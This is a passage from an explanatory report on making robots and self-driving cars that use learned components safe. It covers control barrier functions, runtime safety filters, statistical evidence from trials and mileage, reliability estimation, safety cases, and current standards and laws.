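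### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system hands over control completely, while a safety filter can adjust each command just enough to keep the robot safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the two approaches by whether the correction is a switch or a gradual adjustment.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the robot's state. Engineers design h to be zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then finds the command u that minimises

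(u − proposed command)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side of the condition, dh/dt, is the rate at which h changes. The positive constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. When the robot is far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. As h nears zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

Consider a robot moving straight towards a wall at speed v. Its distance from the wall is d, and it can brake at a. A suitable function is

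h = d − v²/(2a)

The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance left after an emergency stop. If h were d alone, a robot 1 centimetre from the wall at full speed would count as safe. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop.

If u is the robot's acceleration towards the wall, then dh/dt is −v − vu/a. The condition becomes

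u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table shows the limit at 1 metre a second, with α set to 2 per second.

| Distance from wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m | 1 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | −1 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the filter leaves it unchanged at 1 metre from the wall and reduces it to zero at 0.75 metres. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative, so the robot always has a permitted command.

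This guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. A delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes respond adds 0.1 metres, so the robot needs 0.35 metres to stop. A slippery floor that halves the braking doubles the braking distance from 0.25 to 0.5 metres, before adding any delay. Engineers have to include the worst delay and the weakest braking they expect, or the filter will act too late.

Such filters can work on fast machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024, in which a filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The commands came from a person rather than a learned policy, but the tests are good evidence that a filter can restrain a source of bad commands without information about how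 the source works.

### When the filter receives the wrong distance

A barrier function protects against bad commands but not against bad measurements. Suppose the robot is 0.2 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre a second, but a camera model reports 0.5 metres. The filter correctly applies its formula to the reported distance, calculates h as 0.25 and allows gentle braking. The true value of h is −0.05, so even full braking would no longer prevent a collision, and the robot would hit the wall at about 0.45 metres a second or more.

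If engineers know that the reported distance is never more than 0.3 metres too long, they can subtract 0.3 from h. With the delay included, the robot must then be able to start full braking at a reported distance of 0.65 metres. Whenever the camera is right, the robot will stop at least 0.3 metres short of the wall, so it may be useless for placing things on a shelf. If the model can miss the wall altogether, no margin is large enough.

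Tests of barrier functions often leave this problem out. In *SAFE-TAXI* (2025), four small aircraft safely crossed an intersection on the ground, using positions from an indoor motion-capture system with 60 cameras. The experiment tested the planning and control, but an aircraft at an airport wouldn't have those measurements.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) uses a more self-sufficient filter for a drone, one that is hand-written and needs no map or trained model. The researchers added it when their tests exposed the limits of an earlier, learned safety layer. The filter detects nearby obstacles with a depth camera and keeps them in memory for up to 15 seconds after detection, so it can still account for obstacles beside the drone that have left the camera's view. However, it places remembered obstacles according to the drone's estimated position, so if that estimate drifts, the obstacles' stored positions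 become wrong too.

### Independent sensors and physical limits

A safeguard is more likely to catch a perception error if it gets its information from a different source. A bumper switch or a laser scanner can detect a wall that a camera model missed. Running a second copy of the same model doesn't help, because both copies make the same mistake. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry also worries about software faults shared by identical copies, and that its established defence is to use different designs.

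The extra sensors do not have to be on the robot. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes controllers from Fort Robotics that combine information from several sources, and reports that sensors mounted around a workspace can help govern a humanoid. An independent safeguard must also be active while the learned model is in control. The Volvo in the Tempe accident had its own emergency braking, but it was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

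Limits on speed and force can reduce harm even when every perception system is wrong. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. A cap on motor torque limits how hard the arm can push, whatever the policy commands. These limits don't make the policy more accurate, so a slow arm can still pour hot water over someone's hand. A strict force limit can also leave the arm too weak to lift a full pan.

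Some robot arms adjust their speed according to what is nearby. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which can reach 10 metres a second, operates without a fence, detecting objects within range and adjusting its speed. An independent company certified the arm to two industrial safety standards. The manufacturer says the design removes the usual trade-off between safety and speed, but the announcement gives no figures for how much the arm slows down around people.

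### Safety filters learned from images

Engineers can write a formula for distance from a wall, but not for how close an open bag is to spilling. Researchers have trained safety filters on camera images for hazards like spilling.

One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. A second network estimates how close the robot will come to a failure if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If a proposed action would bring this estimate below a threshold, the filter substitutes a safer action. The estimate plays the same role as h, but it is learned from examples of spills and near-spills instead of derived from geometry.

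This extends safeguards to hazards that nobody can describe in equations, but it adds a second learned component with its own faults. If the filter was trained only on dry rice, it may badly misjudge a bag of soup. It may also use the same camera as the policy, so one smear on the lens can mislead both. The decision to add a hand-written filter to the *Aero-VPA* drone and the yellow lines that the TaxiNet detector missed are both reasons to keep simpler protections too.

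### Trying again after a failed grasp

Many robot failures are not dangerous and need a second attempt more than an emergency stop. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into short stages and checks the positions of the gripper, object and target at critical moments, such as when the gripper closes. The robot adjusts if the object is slightly out of place and repeats the stage if the grasp has failed. The same vision-language-action model carries out the normal movements and the corrections.

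Xiao and colleagues started simulated robots in the middle of a failure and measured how often they recovered. All versions had trained on the same number of correction examples. For the model π0, the checks raised recovery from 38.8 to 57.2 per cent after simple failures, such as a missed grasp. After harder failures, such as a dropped or tipped object, the rate rose only from 15.8 to 21.2 per cent. The checks rely on learned models to find objects and estimate depth, so they can also be wrong.

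Another method returns the robot to an earlier position from which its policy was working well. In *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose between continuing, going back a few steps, letting go and going back further, and starting again. The method improved success on simulated LIBERO tasks by up to 13.7 per cent under normal conditions and up to 39.2 per cent under disturbances. Starting again is easy in a simulator, which puts every object back in its place, but returning a physical robot to an earlier position does not undo damage such as a broken glass.

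### When switching off is dangerous

An emergency stop usually works well for an arm bolted to a bench. Cutting the power removes the force that moves the arm, and brakes in the joints can hold it in place. The arm may still grip someone's sleeve, but it won't topple over.

A standing humanoid keeps its balance only by constantly correcting its posture. Without power, it can fall on anyone standing closer than the robot is tall. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), according to Mint, and a safety engineer quoted in the article warns that one could crush a person. The makers in the article knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by a humanoid.

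The robot therefore needs a controlled way to reach a position where it can safely lose power. Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to regain its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If that fails, the company's founder told Mint, the robot collapses onto itself. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that a new robot from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling in advance shortens the fall, but the robot has to detect the person first, and its motors and balance controller must still work.

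Existing safety standards leave a gap for robots that must actively balance. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the International Organization for Standardization is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots of this kind, including two-legged and four-legged machines, which may fall when they lose power. The organization aims to publish it around May 2028. Until then, a simple alternative is to separate robots from people. At one car-parts factory, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

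### The price of caution

A safeguard can prevent nearly every accident by blocking nearly all movement. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measured this trade-off on a simplified TaxiNet with 16 possible states. Its filters, called shields, block any steering action that is not likely enough to be safe, given the camera network's known error rates. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action.

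The table shows results from 200 simulated runs of each shield, at the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the latest camera reading | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Also uses earlier readings | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Also allows for uncertainty in the error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The first shield had by far the lowest failure rate but never finished a run. The third was the best compromise, but it still failed in a quarter of runs, so even careful reasoning about errors could not make up for such an unreliable camera network. On a pole-balancing task, where each reading was almost enough to identify the true state, every shield completed at least 97 per cent of runs and none got stuck. Better perception therefore makes a safeguard less disruptive as well as more reliable.

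The formal guarantees also weaken over many steps. If each step has at least a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The best shield did better than this, avoiding failure in 66 per cent of runs at this setting, but an airport would require a far higher rate.

Stricter detection has a similar drawback. When Chakraborty and colleagues tightened their detector's threshold, it caught 99.9 per cent of the dangerous images from a San Francisco runway on a clear evening. But it classified only 72.3 per cent of all images correctly, down from 84.8 per cent, and nearly all its mistakes were safe images flagged as dangerous. On a working runway, an aircraft that stops because of a false alarm may block another that is landing.

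Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and is right 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes. If a safeguard also stops 1 per cent of the correct movements, that adds 99 needless stops a day. If a worker takes 30 seconds to clear each one, the robot loses about 50 minutes a day, and its operators might be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

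A safeguard's usefulness depends largely on what the robot can do after an alarm. The planner in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) always keeps a safe recovery area within reach, but its monitor sometimes triggers the fallback needlessly, and the robot cannot return to its normal task afterwards. In Cofer's design, the aircraft can slow down before it has to halt and speed up again once the network's input looks familiar. A false alarm may then delay the trip by a few seconds rather than end it, so engineers can set the monitor to react earlier.

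## What evidence would justify relying on a learned component?

Safeguards reduce failures but rarely eliminate them, so someone still has to decide whether the remaining failures are rare enough. The most direct evidence comes from counting failures in trials, which works well for minor, fairly frequent failures such as a dropped spoon. For rare and serious failures, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical, so engineers have to rely partly on arguments about how they designed and checked the robot.

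### What 50 runs can show

Suppose the household arm loads a dishwasher successfully in 48 of 50 runs, or 96 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 86.3 to 99.5 per cent. An arm with the lowest rate in that range would succeed in 48 or more runs in only 2.5 per cent of such tests, and an arm with the highest rate would succeed in 48 or fewer in only 2.5 per cent. The arm might therefore fail as rarely as once in 200 runs or as often as once in seven.

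A perfect record also has limits. If a robot fails with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below one in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A robot with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would complete that many without failing only 5 per cent of the time (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000). At two minutes per run, including resetting the table, the test takes 100 hours. If the engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,740 runs.

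The phone-packing policy trained with 96 robots failed 2 of its 120 test attempts. By the same reasoning, its true failure rate could be from 0.2 to 5.9 per cent. The test shows convincingly that the policy improved on its predecessor, which failed 25 times, but it gives a factory only a rough idea of how many boxes a person will have to repack.

### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers in the United States. The table gives their estimate for deaths and the results of the same formula for injuries and crashes.

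| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. This is the best case, in which nobody dies. The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the death rate for human drivers is known exactly. That rate covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. Accepting 50 per cent confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for components, would cut the distance to about 64 million miles.

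Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish the death rate for self-driving cars before they go on sale.

By June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million needed if there are no deaths (see table). However, *Data*, an article on the news site tucson.com, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the distance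 needed to about 435 million miles.

The evidence about serious injuries is much stronger, because human drivers cause enough of them to detect a difference. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes means about 3 crashes where 58 would be expected. A count that small could partly be luck, but even on a pessimistic estimate the reduction is about 85 per cent.

The size of the benefit depends on which crashes the researchers count. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles. The analysis found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers had. The difference ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Companies must report even tiny bumps, so the researchers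 had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes. Waymo's comparison of injury crashes adjusts instead for an estimate that police records miss 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes.

### When 3,000 runs count as 275

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. In practice, runs in the same session share a set-up and an operator, which can make their results resemble one another. If someone knocks the camera before a session, every run in that session is affected. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

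effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each session, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same session. Suppose engineers do 3,000 runs in 30 sessions of 100, and the correlation is 0.1. The runs are then worth about 275 independent ones. If none fails, the engineers can claim a failure rate below about one in 90 rather than one in 1,000. Longer sessions would hardly help, since even a million runs in the same 30 sessions would be worth no more than 300. They need more sessions, on different days and in different kitchens.

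Trial results also lose their value as evidence when conditions change. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a policy for folding shirts that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After reorganising the laboratory, they tested the same policy with the shirts in the same starting positions, and it failed in all eight runs. If its true success rate had still been 65 per cent, eight straight failures would have happened about once in 4,400 such tests.

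Retraining can also make earlier results out of date, because it changes the policy even when the room stays the same. The 96 phone-packing robots could complete 3,000 attempts in about two hours, but the researchers updated the policy throughout the day, so the morning's successes came from a model that no longer controlled the robots in the afternoon. A new version is usually better on average, but it can also add a failure, as when a Waymo update led cars to drive on past school buses. At two million miles a week, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long.

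### Comparing two policies

Engineers often need to know only whether a new policy is better than the old one, but even this takes more runs than many research teams do. If one policy succeeds in 60 per cent of 20 trials and another in 70 per cent, the difference could easily be due to chance. Two policies with the same true success rate of 65 per cent would differ by at least 10 percentage points in roughly six out of ten such comparisons. To detect a real difference of this size reliably, engineers would need about 350 runs of each policy.

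Uncontrolled differences in test conditions can be as misleading as chance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting positions. The policies had similar success rates, 72 and 80 per cent, but both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from one. If a team had tested one policy mainly from the easy positions and the other mainly from the hard ones, the first would have wrongly appeared much better.

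The researchers recommend marking the starting positions, alternating between the policies in a single session, and not telling the scorer which policy is in control. They also recommend writing down beforehand what counts as success. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup on the table and tip it over, two scored the run as a failure and one as a success.

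Scoring each stage of a task separately gives more information per run. The table shows how three policies did at flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate.

| Policy | Flipped the pancake | Picked it up afterwards | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| B | 16 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| C | 23 of 23 | 5 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time, although it looks almost useless from the last column. Its engineers would know to work on the step where the robot lifts the pancake. The difference between A and B could easily be due to chance.

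Engineers are also more likely to find a false difference between two policies if they check the results every few runs and stop as soon as one seems ahead. An ordinary statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between two equally good policies. If engineers apply it five times as the results come in, that chance rises to about 14 per cent. A sequential test uses stricter limits to allow for repeated checking, so engineers can stop early without raising the chance of a false finding. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test called STEP, which needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures other than plain success and failure, such as partial scores like those for the pancakes.

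A valid comparison of two policies doesn't show that the better one is good enough. A robot arm that drops a glass every 40 runs is better than one that drops a glass every 20, but few people would accept either failure rate at home.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Simulated runs are cheap, and engineers can use them to search for conditions in which the robot fails. The TaxiNet tests, which varied the weather and time of day, showed that the network had trouble with shadows and crossing runways before any aircraft was at risk.

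Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish this kind of testing, which aims to find as many errors as possible, from testing that aims to estimate how often errors will occur in use. A successful search produces far more failures than the robot will have in practice. Suppose a drone meets low sun over water in 0.1 per cent of its flights, but engineers put half of 2,000 simulated flights in those conditions. It fails in 100 of these 1,000 flights and in one of the other 1,000. The raw failure rate is about 5 per cent. Weighting each condition by how common it is gives

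0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11 per cent. The low sun turns out to contribute less than a tenth of the expected failures, although it produced nearly all the failures in the search. Repairing it may still be worthwhile if those failures are the ones that end in a crash.

For very rare errors, Dong and colleagues use a method called multilevel splitting. It starts with random variations of an image, keeps the 10% that come closest to fooling the model, varies those again, and repeats. Because each stage keeps one variation in ten, six stages are enough to reach an error with a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 images per stage, this takes about 6,000 images, whereas plain random sampling would need millions.

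Both calculations depend on the accuracy of the simulator and of the estimate of how common each condition is. Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary, but accept it as evidence only if it covers enough situations and engineers can justify its realism and have checked it with at least some real tests.

### Combining robustness with everyday use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, turned this weighting into a general method for classifiers. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and estimates

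P(wrong label) = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model labels wrongly. This is Burton's sum over inputs, with similar inputs grouped together. The weights wᵢ describe how people use the robot, which engineers call the operational profile.

Suppose a dish-sorting model mislabels 0.1 per cent of plates, 1 per cent of bowls and 20 per cent of shiny pans. In a kitchen where 90 per cent of the dishes are plates, 9 per cent are bowls and 1 per cent are shiny pans, the overall error rate is 0.38 per cent. In a restaurant where the shares are 81, 9 and 10 per cent, it is about 2.2 per cent. The engineers can calculate the second figure without retesting the model, as long as the pans look much the same in both places.

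Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels. They find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, then divide the square into 62,500 cells slightly smaller than this distance, so that each cell should have only one correct label. They estimate the cells' weights from how densely the recorded examples lie in each part of the square. Then they draw random points in each cell and count how many the model mislabels. To be cautious, they count a cell that contains examples of both labels as entirely wrong.

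Most cells contain no examples, so they have no recorded correct label. Zhao and colleagues take the model's most frequent answer in the cell as correct. This is a serious weakness, because if the model gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell, it is counted as always right there.

The published results give reasons for caution. Dong and colleagues estimate an error rate of 0.49 per cent for this example, but the model got 1.8 per cent of the test examples wrong. The two figures should be close if the test set was a fair sample of everyday use. Their upper limit for the error rate, 0.4899 per cent, is also suspiciously near the estimate of 0.4891. They seem to have added a multiple of the listed variance, but their formula requires its square root. Unless the listed figure is actually a standard deviation, the limit should be about 0.9 per cent.

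### An underwater inspection robot

Dong and colleagues adapted the method to images and tried it on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment. Its neural network has to recognise six objects, including an oil barrel, a gas tank and the robot's docking cage.

Dividing the images themselves into cells would be impractical, because even if eight numbers were enough to describe an image, 250 steps for each would produce about 15 billion billion cells. The researchers therefore trained another network to compress each image into eight numbers, used these to estimate how common each kind of image was, and tested the model only around a random sample of the recorded images. The estimates stabilized as the sample grew. The researchers also showed that training on deliberately disturbed images made the underwater model more reliable.

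On a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training made the model less sensitive to small disturbances, but its average precision on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Measuring only resistance to disturbances would have missed this drop, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall.

The method estimates only how often the robot mislabels objects. It does not cover how often the robot misjudges an object's position, recognises it too late or loses track of it. In San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi's critical error was misjudging a woman's position rather than mislabelling her, so an estimate of labelling errors would not have covered it.

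### From a hazard to the evidence

The rate at which a model produces wrong labels becomes useful once engineers know what a wrong label can lead to. They set out the possible consequences in a safety case, which uses claims, evidence for them, and reasoning connecting the two to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. British law requires safety cases for nuclear plants, among other things.

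For the underwater robot, engineers first list what must not happen, such as the robot coming too close to a pipeline. They then check the connections between software components and ask what would happen if the data arrived too late, had the wrong value or did not arrive at all. For example, if the object detector passed a wrong label to the path planner, the robot could steer erratically and collide with something.

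They arrange these chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events lead to the hazard. With probabilities for the individual events, they can calculate the probability of the hazard, or work backwards to find how reliable each component has to be. Suppose the camera model mislabels a pipeline once in 1,000 approaches, and a separate sonar fails to detect it once in 100. If these errors are independent, both occur in one approach in 100,000. But if a tenth of the camera's errors come from clouds of bubbles that also blind the sonar, both occur in about one approach in 9,000. Each sensor's measured error rate is the same either way, so the safety case also needs evidence that the errors are independent.

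Somebody must also decide what probability is acceptable. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, while a British principle requires reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Dong and colleagues suggest setting a target for the underwater robot by comparing it with human divers and remotely controlled vehicles. They found too little data on how often those have accidents, so their safety case doesn't give a numerical target.

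### How an accurate model can cause an accident

Engineers need to look for hazards in a model's correct outputs as well as its mistakes. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard by whether its output was accurate and whether the engineers expected the behaviour from their tests. The table gives the paper's examples.

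| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | A car correctly measures its distance from a lane line, but road workers have replaced that line | A car judges a lane line to be farther away than it is |
| Unexpected behaviour | An aircraft turns left to avoid a collision, a sensible move except where the rules require both aircraft to turn right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

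The lane-keeping car shows how to trace a component's output to a hazard. Its camera model estimates the distance to the lines on either side, and the controller steers to stay between them. Suppose the car is 1.9 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 0.8 metres on each side. The engineers require the distance estimate to be within 0.3 metres of the truth. An error of 0.28 metres meets the requirement and does no harm.

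At some roadworks, the lane narrows to 2.4 metres, leaving 0.25 metres on each side of the car. The same 0.28-metre error still meets the requirement but now takes the car over the line into the next lane. The requirement was wrong because the engineers had not derived it from the narrowest lane the car would drive in. If the old lines are still visible, the model may measure from the wrong one, so even a perfect distance estimate can lead the car out of its lane.

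The remedy depends on the kind of contribution. For the old lines, engineers can add roadworks to the training and test data. For the narrow lane, they can tighten the requirement or keep the car away from such lanes. They can't apply either remedy to behaviour that nobody expected, so Smith and colleagues rely more on protection during operation, such as runtime monitors and a second component with a different design.

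Smith and colleagues also provide a template for this part of a safety case. For each output, the engineers must show either that it is harmless when accurate or that another part of the system blocks it when it passes a safety limit, and then that they have dealt with each known cause. Smith and colleagues explicitly assume that the system can detect when an output passes the limit, but tests of runtime monitors show how often that assumption can fail. They also leave out hazards that arise from interactions between components, which contributed to both the Tempe and the San Francisco accidents.

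### Why older standards fit learned code poorly

Functional-safety standards have engineers identify hazards, derive requirements from them, design a system to meet those requirements and test it. ISO 26262, the best-known one for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For software, it assumes that engineers can break a requirement into smaller ones until each matches a piece of code they can read and test. In 2017, Salay and colleagues pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that many of the standard's methods don't suit a trained model.

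"Detect every pedestrian" is hard to break down in this way because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Smith and colleagues note that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't write a full specification. The National Academies describe the training data as the model's real but incomplete specification, since no dataset contains every possible image. Safety then depends on the model producing reasonable outputs for images that fall between the examples, which is hard to guarantee for some learning methods.

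Traditional measures of thorough testing also mean little for neural networks. For hand-written code, engineers check that the tests have run every line, including rarely used branches. In a typical neural network, one photograph runs nearly all the code, because every image goes through the same multiplications. Tests can therefore satisfy this measure without including any images of pedestrians. Mathematical proofs can rule out failures from some small disturbances, but the National Academies report that these methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

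A robot may not reliably stay within its approved operating domain if it uses a learned model to detect the domain's limits. For example, a car approved only for clear weather may use a learned model to recognise fog, and that model also makes mistakes.

### Standards and laws that apply now

Newer documents address some of these gaps.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned | Published in 2022 |
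| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition published in 2023 |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | In preparation, planned for about May 2028 |
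| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, with stricter rules for high-risk uses | In force since August 2024, applying in stages |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it hardly applies when a working detector misses a pedestrian because its training data contained too few people in dark clothing. ISO 21448 fills this gap, the most obvious in ISO 26262. UL 4600 requires a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The National Academies cite UL 4600 as a good example of how to document a system's safety, from design decisions to test procedures.

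The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them, so their publication dates do not set deadlines. The two EU regulations are binding. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learned monitor that stops an arm when a person comes near may therefore need an outside assessment, even if the policy that moves the arm does not.

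The AI Act originally set most of its high-risk rules to start in August 2026, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery to start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers therefore need to check for amendments to the 2024 text before planning around its dates.

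### Can good engineering replace a measured failure rate?

Much of a safety case is evidence about process, showing that engineers looked for hazards, collected suitable data, tested known dangers and fixed what they found. People disagree about whether this evidence can justify relying on a learned component whose failure rate nobody has measured.

The best argument for relying on a safety case is that there may be no alternative. Kalra and Paddock's figures show that the death rate cannot be measured before release, and waiting for certainty also means more deaths if the new cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo takes this position. It uses its safety case to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against crash statistics.

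The objection to relying on a careful process is that it can still produce an unreliable model. Dong and colleagues argue that safety cases for learned components need explicit probabilities because the components' behaviour is so uncertain. They also acknowledge that an analysis may be inadequate if the analysts lack experience or data. If nobody thinks of a hazard, it won't be in the fault tree, and the safety argument will still look complete.

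The cars that Waymo's process approved rarely injure people, which is good evidence that the process handles ordinary traffic dangers well. But it also approved cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, both before and after a repair. A company's success with common dangers therefore doesn't show that its process will find rare ones.

Process evidence is convincing for a specific, checkable claim, such as that the car now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It is weak support for a claim about everything that might go wrong. A company could make it more persuasive by publishing, before a release, how many failures of each kind it expects and then comparing this forecast with what happens. If the forecasts are repeatedly right for frequent failures, there is more reason to trust them for rare ones, though rare failures may have quite different causes.

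The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the robot can do. A dishwashing arm that makes 200 movements a day and fails once in 1,000 will fail about once every five days, which may be acceptable if the worst result is a broken plate. If the arm also carries boiling water, its owner might want fewer than one scalding in 10 million movements. Showing this by trials would take about 30 million movements without a scalding, or more than 400 years for a single arm. Building the arm so that it can't pick up a kettle is much easier than running those trials.
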